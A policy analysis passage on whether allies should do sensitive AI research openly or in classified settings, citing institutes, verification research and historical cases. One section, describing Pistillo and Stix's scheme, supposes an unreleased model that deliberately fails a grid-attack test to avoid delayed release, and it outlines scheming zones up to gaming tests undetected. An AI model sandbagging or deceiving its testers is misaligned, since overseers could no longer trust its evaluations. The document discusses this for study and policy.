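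The White House's request was not a classification decision, and it may only have meant that Britain had to wait. Still, it is a problem for people who want to do classified work in a small circle of allies, because they assume the United States will let its closest partners in once the work is secret and secure. The 2026 order doesn't promise this, even to Britain.

### How much rivals learn from open research

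The leakage argument is clearly right about published recipes. It is harder to say how much rivals gain from open research in general. The NSF asked JASON, the scientific advisory group, this question after several incidents raised fears that other countries were exploiting American universities. JASON looked at both classified and public evidence.

JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) found that some researchers had not reported outside commitments or conflicts of interest, and that some collaborations gave the American side too little in return. It connected these problems to the actions of the Chinese government and Chinese institutions. But it also found that the "scale and scope of the problem remain poorly defined". University leaders, academics and government agencies disagreed about how serious the problem was and how much harm new restrictions might do.

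JASON recommended treating the problem mainly as a matter of research integrity. Researchers would have to disclose all their commitments, and universities and the NSF would investigate failures to disclose much as they investigate scientific misconduct. The NSF would also give universities tools to judge the risks of a particular collaboration. JASON opposed restricting access to whole areas of fundamental research, and it wanted the NSF to discourage new categories of controlled unclassified information. The American Institute of Physics reported that the NSF conceded in its response that some data might still need protection for military or economic reasons.

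Secrecy had made the problem harder to deal with. Intelligence officials briefed academics on the threat but couldn't show them all the evidence, and some audiences reacted with "disbelief and derision", according to the Federation of American Scientists. JASON therefore encouraged the government to declassify more information about foreign influence.

JASON's report gives a good reason not to classify ordinary AI research, but its case is weaker for the most dangerous findings. Disclosure rules may catch a professor who hides a contract with a Chinese university, but they don't stop a stranger from downloading her paper. The 1985 policy that JASON wanted to reaffirm also allows classification where national security requires it, and a working method for attacking a power grid is an obvious candidate.

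The national laboratories now attract similar worries because many of them admit large numbers of foreign scientists alongside their secret work. In 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to keep citizens of China, Russia and several other adversaries out of the laboratories unless the government granted a waiver. Such a bill addresses the fear of spies without classifying more research or excluding British or Japanese scientists, but people in China could still read what the laboratories publish.

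### When classified systems leak

Classification has failed badly too. In 2022, Jack Teixeira, a junior computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a Top Secret clearance, began sharing classified information with friends on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. The documents spread more widely and became public in April 2023. Many concerned the war in Ukraine, and some revealed American spying on allies, including South Korea. Teixeira pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence in 2024.

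The leaker didn't need to know most of what he read. His job was to keep the computers running, which gave him access to a network full of other people's secrets. The "need to know" rule protects information only if somebody enforces it, and a project that shares its secrets with several governments relies on all of them to enforce it. The leak also shows that allies take a risk when they trust American security, since their own information may be on the same network.

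Supporters of a small circle can reply that leaks like Teixeira's are a reason to keep it small. The network he used served a very large number of people, while a team studying one model might have thirty. Agencies can also make insider theft harder. After Edward Snowden took a huge collection of NSA documents in 2013, the agency began to require two people to approve high-risk tasks and watched its staff more closely for unusual behaviour, as AI Frontiers describes. Even if classified work leaks after three years, it has stayed secret until then, whereas a published paper is available to everyone immediately.

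This reply is fairly convincing for a working attack on a grid, because even a year's delay would give utilities time to fix the flaw. It is weaker for general findings about how models behave, because rivals may well discover these for themselves. Keeping them secret would then mainly slow down the utilities and allied researchers who could have used them.

### A middle tier for allies

Research might not have to be either secret or open to everyone. *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon, 2026) proposes three tiers. Wagner and Simon wrote it for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy and military restraint, mainly to protect useful scientific work with China from blanket suspicion. But the middle tier is also directly relevant to research with allies.

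Green research would be open to everyone under the 1985 policy. Yellow research would be unclassified, but in some fields only the Five Eyes and selected partners could take part, and they would have to register their projects. In other yellow fields, a university would judge each collaboration on its merits. Red research would be classified or restricted to Americans, with no foreign collaboration "outside cleared channels".

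Wagner and Simon assign fields to tiers by asking what harm could result, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A field is green if all three risks are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences alone would be catastrophic. University security officers would decide on individual yellow projects in consultation with government agencies, and an expert panel would review the list of fields every year.

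They provisionally put AI as a whole in the red tier, but suggest that theoretical machine learning and some other parts could move to yellow or green. Defensive cybersecurity is yellow and open to allies. Offensive cyber work is red, so even two authors who want more openness would keep it secret. They describe the list as a starting point for discussion and compiled it with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so the exact placement of any field shouldn't carry much weight.

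The grid test would be hard to assign to a tier because its purpose is defensive, but the team has to find out how well a model attacks. A sensible reading would put the simulation and the scores in the yellow tier, where British researchers could work on them without clearances, and any working attack on real equipment in the red tier. This would address the strongest objection to open research, that it could provide recipes for attacks, without making the whole project secret.

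The yellow tier also has problems. JASON advised against putting intermediate barriers around fundamental research because it thought the rules for controlled unclassified information were poorly suited to such work. The tier also fits badly with the 1985 policy that Wagner and Simon say their scheme is based on, and a project could lose its exclusion from export controls because of the tier's nationality limits.

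Wagner and Simon also leave open which countries count as allies. They mention the Five Eyes alone, a larger group that adds Japan, South Korea, the European Union and NATO, and one whose members vary by field. If only the Five Eyes counted, a Japanese or French researcher would be excluded from yellow research even though none of it is secret.

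## The case for civilian institutes with a classified side

Someone still has to decide which parts of a project are too dangerous to share, and then carry out those parts. Supporters of a mixed arrangement would give both jobs to a civilian institute with a small team that holds security clearances.

In the grid example, the institute would run the simulation in the open with colleagues from Britain, Japan or France. A few cleared staff would then compare the simulation with the government's survey of real substations. They might tell their colleagues that the simulation made the last step of the attack too easy, without explaining how they knew. The open team would get a check it couldn't do itself, and allies without clearances could still work on most of the project.

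Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) set out this position at length in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, written for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Philip Zelikow is a historian and former diplomat, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar a former judge on California's Supreme Court, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny the former director of IARPA. They showed drafts to officials in several governments and to leading AI companies. The essay is therefore a good guide to what people close to the decisions thought in late 2024, but it isn't an outsider's assessment.

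### Testing products and preparing for enemies

The British and American AI institutes began by testing private companies' models before release. Zelikow and colleagues want them to continue, and to test for possible misuse as well as the uses a model's maker expects. The institutes would report the risks and leave elected governments to weigh them against the benefits. They would also publish voluntary guidance, which courts could use to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care. Most of this work could presumably stay unclassified.

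The essay's main addition is the separate job of finding out what an enemy could build. A hostile government might train its own model on military records, criminal data or sensor readings that no Western company has. Testing a company's chatbot would reveal little about such a model. The evaluators would have to push the most advanced models available to do what an enemy might want, and sometimes train models specifically to be capable of terrible harm. Zelikow and colleagues call this a "fraught, humbling, and morally challenging necessity".

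They give two reasons for building such a model. People who study a threat are usually the best at countering it, which is why vaccine researchers work with dangerous pathogens. Intelligence agencies may also learn from the work what signs to look for when someone else is building one. Companies are unlikely to do this work because it isn't profitable, and they lack the secret intelligence they would need to know which dangers to study.

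For the power grid, product testing would measure how much a commercial model helps a novice cause a blackout. Research on adversaries would examine what a foreign intelligence service could do with a model it had trained on data stolen from grid operators. Both jobs need people who know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities, and both depend on the companies that build the best models. This overlap is the strongest argument for giving both jobs to one institution.

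It also makes the institution much more dangerous. A test score is fairly easy to guard, but a model trained to attack power grids is a weapon if it leaks. Zelikow and colleagues accept that governments would have to regulate this work as strictly as research on the worst pathogens, and probably protect it at the highest of RAND's five security levels. A civilian institute open to foreign visitors can't provide that level of security on its own, so the secret work would need separate premises and staff.

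### A small circle inside wider ones

Zelikow and colleagues would start with the United States and Britain, whose institutes had already signed an agreement and begun testing models together, and add other allies later. Only this small group would take part in the most dangerous work.

The essay argues for choosing new members by where the AI companies, their workforces and the key scientists are, rather than automatically including all of the Five Eyes. That alliance came out of the Second World War and exists mainly to collect signals intelligence, and a country can be good at intercepting messages without having much to offer in AI. By the essay's test, France or Japan might have a better claim than New Zealand, although the essay doesn't say who should join next. It calls approaching other allies perhaps the hardest choice governments would face in 2025.

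The Five Eyes have one large advantage in that their members already know how to share secrets. Zelikow and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest learning from how the alliance built trust and joint counterintelligence. But a new circle that included Japan would have to build some of this from the beginning, so an official who needed an answer next month would probably still use the Five Eyes.

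Larger groups would surround the small circle. Countries that supply chips and other essential hardware could form one group and, in one version, offer the benefits of safe AI to countries that agree to regulate their own AI development. AI institutes everywhere could discuss common safety problems, and China could join some of these discussions. The widest group already exists and produces an international scientific report on AI safety, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had thirty countries on its panel in 2024.

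A clear boundary around the secret work should make the open work easier. British and American scientists could attend a safety meeting with Chinese colleagues without anyone worrying that a dangerous model was on the agenda. The risk is that the boundary could exclude allies such as South Korea from the secret work, along with China.

### Why a civilian institute would lead

One argument for civilian institutes is that officials in London and Washington had already chosen them, and Zelikow and colleagues were reluctant to second-guess that choice. Britain's institute is in its science and technology department, and America's is in the Commerce Department.

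But they also warn that the habits of national security work, and laws such as ITAR, "are bound to obstruct multinational coalition work". An official who has spent twenty years in a defence agency will tend to assume that talking to a foreign colleague requires permission, while a scientist in a civilian department is more likely to ask for permission only when the topic requires it.

This argument is plausible but incomplete. Zelikow and colleagues don't describe a joint AI project that ITAR delayed or stopped. Civilian leadership also doesn't remove the rules, because ITAR applies based on what the technical data are about. If the institute produced controlled data about a weapon, a British researcher could still need authorisation to see them. But a civilian institute can keep more of its work away from subjects that ITAR covers, and avoid applying military caution to that work.

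The other arguments for civilian leadership concern trust. The best AI researchers come from many countries, and Zelikow and colleagues think that enough of them must believe their work makes many countries safer. Allied voters and politicians may also find it easier to support a science institute than a foreign military programme.

Companies matter too, since they own the models. Zelikow and colleagues want the institute to be a go-between that protects companies' intellectual property and stays at arm's length from regulators. Some of this already happens. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes access to the company's systems at various stages of development, and says that governments contribute deep expertise in national security areas such as cybersecurity.

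### Moving a finding between the open and secret sides

A mixed institute needs a way to decide who may see a new finding. Pistillo and Stix proposed one in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024). Both worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

Pistillo and Stix start from the idea that a dangerous ability depends on simpler ones. A thief who wants to empty a bank vault must be able to pick locks, which takes steady hands and some knowledge of how locks work. They call these simpler skills "precursory capabilities", and count a skill as one only if the dangerous act would be impossible without it. They arrange the skills in zones that run from harmless to a red line, a level of risk that nobody should accept without adequate safeguards. The closer a skill is to the red line, the more tightly an institute should guard information about it.

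Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its makers didn't intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Later it can work out that it is less likely to reach its goals if people discover them. Later still it can deceive its testers, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test (sandbagging). Then it can do the same under strong oversight, and finally it can game its tests without anyone noticing.

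Suppose a company runs the grid simulation on an unreleased model. The model fails, but its written reasoning shows that it knew how to cut the power and chose not to, because it expected a high score to delay its release. Under the scheme, the finding would move as follows.

1. The company identifies the behaviour as sandbagging, which belongs in one of the later zones.
2. It tells its national AI institute straight away, without waiting for the release.
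3. The institute restricts the finding more tightly than it would restrict news of an early skill. It might mark it as controlled or classify it, and deal only with company staff who have clearances.
4. The institute alerts its counterparts abroad, provided that they can protect the information. Pistillo and Stix imagine a marking, "REL TO AISI", that would allow release to cleared people at AI institutes who need to know.
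5. For everyone else, the institute writes a tearline, a version of a secret report that leaves out sensitive sources and methods but keeps enough for the reader to act on.

A tearline here might warn that a leading model has deliberately failed a hacking test, and advise testers to check a model's reasoning before trusting a low score. It could leave out the company's name and the details of the attack, which could show a reader how to black out a city. An institute in Singapore could then use the warning to recheck its own results.

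AI institutes are well suited to receiving companies' findings, partly because most of them don't regulate anyone. A company is more willing to report an awkward finding to a body that can't fine it. The European Union's AI Office does have enforcement powers, so Pistillo and Stix suggest a barrier between its testers and its enforcers.

Classifying the finding could be harder than they expect, because a private company made the discovery and the government may not own or control it. An institute could more easily classify what its own staff added, such as a comparison with real substations. Pistillo and Stix thought the UK institute most likely already handled companies' information under a marking for commercially sensitive material, which is well below Secret.

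The zones also depend on people agreeing which skills come first. In the scheming example the order is fairly intuitive, but a model might acquire hacking skills in an order no human would. An institute that waited to see the early skills before warning anyone could then warn them too late.

### Turning secret judgements into open products

Governments already publish conclusions without publishing the intelligence behind them. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes' cyber security agencies jointly warned about frontier AI in the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (NSA, 2026). *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) called the joint warning rare. The agencies expected frontier models to exceed what industry was anticipating and to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

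They advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, replace software that its makers no longer support, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that this advice wasn't new, but said it had become urgent. A power company in Japan can follow it as easily as one in Canada, and its staff don't need security clearances to do so.

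Readers can't check the claim of urgency because the statement contains no test results and names no models or attacks. An engineer who doubts that she has only months must either trust the agencies or look for public evidence. Readers also can't tell how much of the judgement came from secret sources. A researcher therefore gets much less from the statement than a utility does, because she learns that five governments are worried but not what to test.

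A tool that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons is a more useful example, because its makers could measure how well it worked. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether its staff could make Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet give away dangerous information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

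After a year of these tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about building weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing it with the company. Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

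The NNSA and Anthropic couldn't show each other their real data when testing the classifier, because the agency had to protect its secrets and the company its users' privacy. So Anthropic took example prompts from the agency and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

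In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it therefore missed about one harmful prompt in twenty. The lack of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic put overall accuracy at 96.2 per cent, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. If the test used about 300 prompts, only 80 or so were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in thirty would still have about a one-in-fifteen chance of raising no false alarms.

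The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending dangerous prompts without knowing it was running. All of these results come from Anthropic's account of its own product, and outsiders can't check whether the NNSA's list covers the right dangers.

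Even so, the project shows how a small cleared team can help a much larger uncleared one. Anthropic's engineers didn't need to know why a phrase was worrying, because someone who did know graded their answers. A civilian institute could check a grid simulation in the same way. The uncleared team would invent hundreds of grid layouts, and the cleared team would mark each one as realistic or not.

Anthropic mentions no allied government in its account. The company planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, so other companies could use it. But British and French nuclear specialists had no announced role in choosing the warning signs.

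### What allies have agreed so far

Britain has gone furthest in building a network of partners around a civilian institute. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and one of its aims is to share its findings with allies.

The UK's institute gained an Australian partner in May 2026. The *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) says the two countries aim to share expertise on new AI abilities and risks, and to jointly research how to measure and manage them. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* adds that the agreement makes staff exchanges possible. Australia was still setting up its institute, so Britain probably had more to give than to receive. Australia had already signed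 a similar agreement with Canada in March, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026).

The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 comes closest to the mixed position. In the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments recommit their civilian institutes to working together and promise regular exchanges on AI abilities, risks and testing methods. They also plan to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". Ordinary research would thus pass between the institutes, and sensitive reports through the intelligence alliance. The governments have agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

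Using the Five Eyes is sensible because the channels exist and both countries trust them, but it is close to the reflex that Zelikow and colleagues warned against. If Britain does this routinely, Canada and Australia will receive the sensitive reports, while Japan and France, which also have AI institutes, will need another way to get them.

Those countries mostly have to rely on a looser group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of a 2024 summit in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI institutes. The UK government describes AISI as sharing "best practice" through it, which suggests that members exchange testing methods more than results. *Allies and partners*, an Atlantic Council brief (Scott and Pan, 2026), calls the network an excellent starting point, but argues that the United States and Britain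 should also share the results of their advanced tests with other countries, then build systems that let members study the findings together as they come in.

Britain also has the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which approaches the problem from the classified side. According to LASR (2024), the government announced it at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. Security World Market, a trade publication, reported initial funding of £8.22 million. The partners include GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the defence ministry's research laboratory, AISI, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast. The laboratory planned to look for partners abroad, starting with the Five Eyes and NATO.

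According to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, would do research for LASR's national security objectives and work with other academics. Intelligence staff and academics could then work on the same project without sharing a building. Starting with NATO as well as the Five Eyes gives France, Germany and the Netherlands a better chance of joining, though it doesn't improve the chances of Japan or South Korea. LASR's £8.22 million is very little for research on frontier AI, which is presumably why the government invited industry to contribute.

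### Whether the classified side would take over

Allies without clearances have good reason to worry that the classified side of a mixed institute will gradually absorb its attention and its best staff and data. They would still get invitations, papers and guidance, but they would be excluded from the most important work.

Staffing is the most obvious problem. Few people are both excellent at testing AI models and able to get a high clearance, and an institute with 100 technical staff would have noticeably less capacity for open work if ten of them moved to the classified side. Those ten would also be less useful to colleagues doing open work, because they would have to be careful about what they said. Overlap between institutions' work makes the competition for staff worse. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a news report on LASR's launch, said that AISI seemed to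 cover much of the same ground.

The plans also push important work towards the classified side. Zelikow and colleagues reserve the study of enemy models, which they consider the most neglected work, for the small circle. Pistillo and Stix's scheme could let news of a harmless early skill circulate quite freely, but would restrict news of a skill near the red line to people with clearances. An ally without cleared staff would therefore lose access just as the findings became urgent.

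American policy has moved away from civilian leadership. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 had the civilian institute test models in unclassified settings and receive the results of other agencies' classified tests. By June 2026 the NSA's director had the deciding role in cyber testing. The change shows that civilian leadership is easy to reverse, but it doesn't prove that classified work always takes over, because a new administration with different priorities had come to power in between.

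Britain is a partial counterexample. AISI works with the security services but remains in a civilian department, and it still publishes useful results on sensitive subjects, including a comparison of the hacking abilities of open and closed models. So an institute can do classified work without giving up its open research. But outsiders can't tell how much AISI withholds, or whether the withheld work is more important than what it publishes.

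The objection is weaker for data. Allies without clearances wouldn't see a survey of American substations under any arrangement, so they lose nothing if an institute's cleared staff can read it. They may gain a lot if those staff correct the open simulation or write a good tearline. A Japanese institute is clearly better off with this arrangement than with a wholly classified programme. It may be worse off than with a wholly open institute, but only if the open institute could have answered the same questions.

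A government could protect the open side by giving the two sides separate budgets, limiting how long researchers spend on secret work before returning to open work, and requiring the cleared team to write a releasable version of every finding. Neither the UK-Canada announcement nor Australia's overview of its agreement with Britain mentions such rules, so for now, how much the allies receive depends on the goodwill of the people who hold the classified findings.

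## Which sensitive AI questions can be answered without secret information

How much allies lose by not seeing classified findings depends on how many questions require secret information to answer. Researchers need clearances to work on questions that depend on secret information, such as the survey of real substations in the power-grid example. People without clearances can answer other questions using public information, but some of those answers may be too dangerous to publish.

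Organizations doing unclassified work have already published answers to some AI questions that sound as if they should be secret. Governments faced much the same choice between classified and unclassified research in seismology, fusion, cryptography and nuclear disarmament, and we know how those cases turned out.

### Measuring dangerous skills in public

Britain's AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. In simpler tests, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. These test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps across several machines.

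In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a bigger budget would probably do better.

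OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the attack in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three completions in ten attempts for GPT-5.5 and six in ten for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be luck. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed it before and the newer version did so in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower is also closer to the power-grid example, since it includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part.

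Any allied government can read these results. AISI's two posts describe the simulations in outline and give scores, but they don't print the model's commands or list the flaws it exploited, so a reader can compare models without learning how to attack a network. AISI doesn't say whether it withheld anything for security reasons. In February it estimated internally that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but it didn't publish the estimate until May. By then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded that trend.

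The simulations are easier than most real networks. Nobody defends them, the model starts with access to the network, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Researchers can fix most of this without secret information. AISI plans to add active monitoring and staff who respond to an attack as it happens, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders. Plenty of people in private companies know how to defend a network and could help build these tests. But secret information would still be needed to learn how well a particular government's network would hold up, or whether a hostile intelligence service is already using such models, because better simulations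 wouldn't show either.

Publishing the scores also lets outsiders argue about them. After sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of its Mythos models, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. The sceptics argued, among other things, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. But most outsiders couldn't repeat AISI's test, because AISI used versions of the model that Anthropic had given it.

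### Making a virus safely enough to publish

Biology looks like a harder case, since a study of whether AI helps people make viruses might teach readers to make them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the others could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

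The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The trial's three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

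After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely. Too few people completed the core tasks for the trial to settle this. The team had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete them, nearly three times the actual figure. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

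The researchers made the trial safe to publish mainly by using a virus that doesn't cause disease, harmless bacteria for the DNA work, and deliberately unconnected tasks, so nobody made a virus from beginning to end. An advisory board that included experts in biosecurity and national security assessed the risks of publication and approved it. The paper doesn't mention any withheld results, and the team published its analysis code and statistical plan.

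The open trial couldn't show whether a novice could make a dangerous virus, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project. It also used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much better ones. A team in Britain or Japan could repeat the trial with newer models and more people without any secret information. Classification wouldn't help much with testing whether novices can make a real pathogen, because the test would be just as reckless in a secret laboratory. As with the power grid, secret information would mainly help to show whether a lack of skill is what holds dangerous people back.

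### Checking whether countries keep an AI agreement

Researchers have published a good deal on how to find out whether another country is secretly training a forbidden AI model, though this may sound like a job for spies. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has 27 authors from institutions in countries including Britain, the United States, Israel and Sweden. The agreements it covers could bind rivals such as the United States and China, but allies can do much of the research together.

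Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that a country's declared AI work is what the country claims, and that it isn't doing other work in secret. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
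- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering

If a data centre uses far more electricity than its declared work requires, inspectors have reason to suspect that its operator is hiding something.

Openness is an advantage for the devices because both countries have to trust them. The country under inspection will worry that a sensor is a spying tool, and the inspectors will worry that the other side has tampered with it. Baker and colleagues suggest that everyone agree on simple designs, publish them, and inspect the finished devices for anything extra.

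Harack and colleagues describe how inspectors could test a model without seeing it:

1. The inspected country's data centre produces cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix which data and software it used without revealing them.
2. The country later sends the real data and software to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes, then run the inspectors' tests on it.
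4. Only the results leave the building, so the country keeps its model secret and the inspectors keep their test questions secret.

Both groups identify parts of the problem that need governments, most obviously intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names finding the computers used for AI as one of three main goals, and declarations alone would miss a data centre that a country hides. Harack and colleagues expect governments to use satellite images and intelligence operations to check whether declarations are complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run a separate verification effort built on its own intelligence agencies. It notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has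 also relied on member countries' intelligence.

Harack and colleagues also advise governments to keep at least part of their test suites secret, since developers could otherwise prepare a model to pass. Baker and colleagues want experts to attack the finished devices before anyone relies on them, and suggest using either an international competition or intelligence agencies. Only governments could build the neutral data centre and give foreign inspectors access to the sites they need to see. According to Harack and colleagues, detailed rules for AI weapons are the hardest to verify because the politics are so sensitive.

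Baker and colleagues list the unsolved research problems for chips, recording devices and sensors, but not for whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence. They say this is partly because their research is unclassified. Keeping the research unclassified therefore limited what they could contribute, but they could still cover most of the engineering problems.

Many of the proposed devices haven't been built or seriously tested. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that earlier proposals don't assess how far the computing power needed for a violation can fall before verification becomes infeasible. Researchers could probably make progress on this question without secret information, because it depends largely on public facts about chips and algorithms.

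### What openness did for seismology and fusion

In the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. American officials feared that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing underground. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and seismologists couldn't reliably tell the two apart. In 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending heavily on basic seismology, and ARPA (now DARPA) soon began Project Vela Uniform.

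Vela Uniform did much of its work in the open. It paid for standard instruments at about 120 stations in some 60 countries, and researchers could get copies of the recordings. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth describes in *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) how this military money transformed a small academic field. Meanwhile, the US Air Force ran a separate secret network to monitor Soviet tests, and the government kept the size of many American explosions classified.

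Seismologists learned to identify most explosions by comparing waves that travel deep through the Earth with waves that travel along its surface. An earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion with equally strong deep waves. The recordings also provided some of the best evidence for plate tectonics, although the stations were not funded to study it.

Academics working in the open later corrected government researchers who worked in secret. In the 1970s and 1980s, some American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist who took part in the dispute, recounts it in *Silencing the Bomb* (2017). The government had based its estimates of Soviet explosions on experience in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under the main Soviet site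 in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger there. Sykes and other academics argued that the government was overestimating Soviet tests, and the government eventually changed its method. In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's sites, and the results supported the academics.

This is probably the best historical evidence for doing sensitive research in the open, because cleared experts made an important mistake that uncleared ones could find. But the academics would have found the work easier if the government had released more about its own explosions. Vela Uniform also didn't produce a complete test ban. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

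Controlled fusion allows a rough comparison between secret and open research in the same field. Fusion joins light atoms to release energy, as the sun does. In the early 1950s, American, British and Soviet scientists were all secretly trying to build a fusion reactor. One reason for the secrecy was that a reactor's neutrons could be used to make plutonium for bombs. Joan Lisa Bromberg describes the American effort in *Fusion* (1982).

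In 1956 Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb project, surprised his hosts at a British atomic laboratory by lecturing on Soviet fusion research. The United States and Britain declassified nearly all research on confining fusion fuel with magnets in 1958, in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva. Scientists there found that their countries had each spent money building similar machines and had the same trouble keeping the hot gas from escaping its magnetic field.

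The biggest benefit came ten years later. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak had heated gas to about ten million degrees, far hotter than comparable Western machines could reach. Many Western physicists doubted the measurement. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969 and confirmed the result, as team member Michael Forrest describes in *Lasers Across the Cherry Orchards* (2011). The team probably could not have done this if the Soviet reactor had been secret. By 1970 Princeton had converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak.

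Openness didn't make fusion power arrive quickly, and the field might have improved after 1958 anyway as it matured. Governments also opened it up only once a useful reactor looked distant. They kept parts of laser fusion secret for decades longer, because the design of its fuel pellets has more in common with that of hydrogen bombs.

### A secret discovery that outsiders repeated

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. It works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but can't easily work out which two primes produced a given answer. A recipient can therefore publish the product so that anyone can encode a message with it, and keep secret the two primes needed to decode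 it. Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a different method in 1974.

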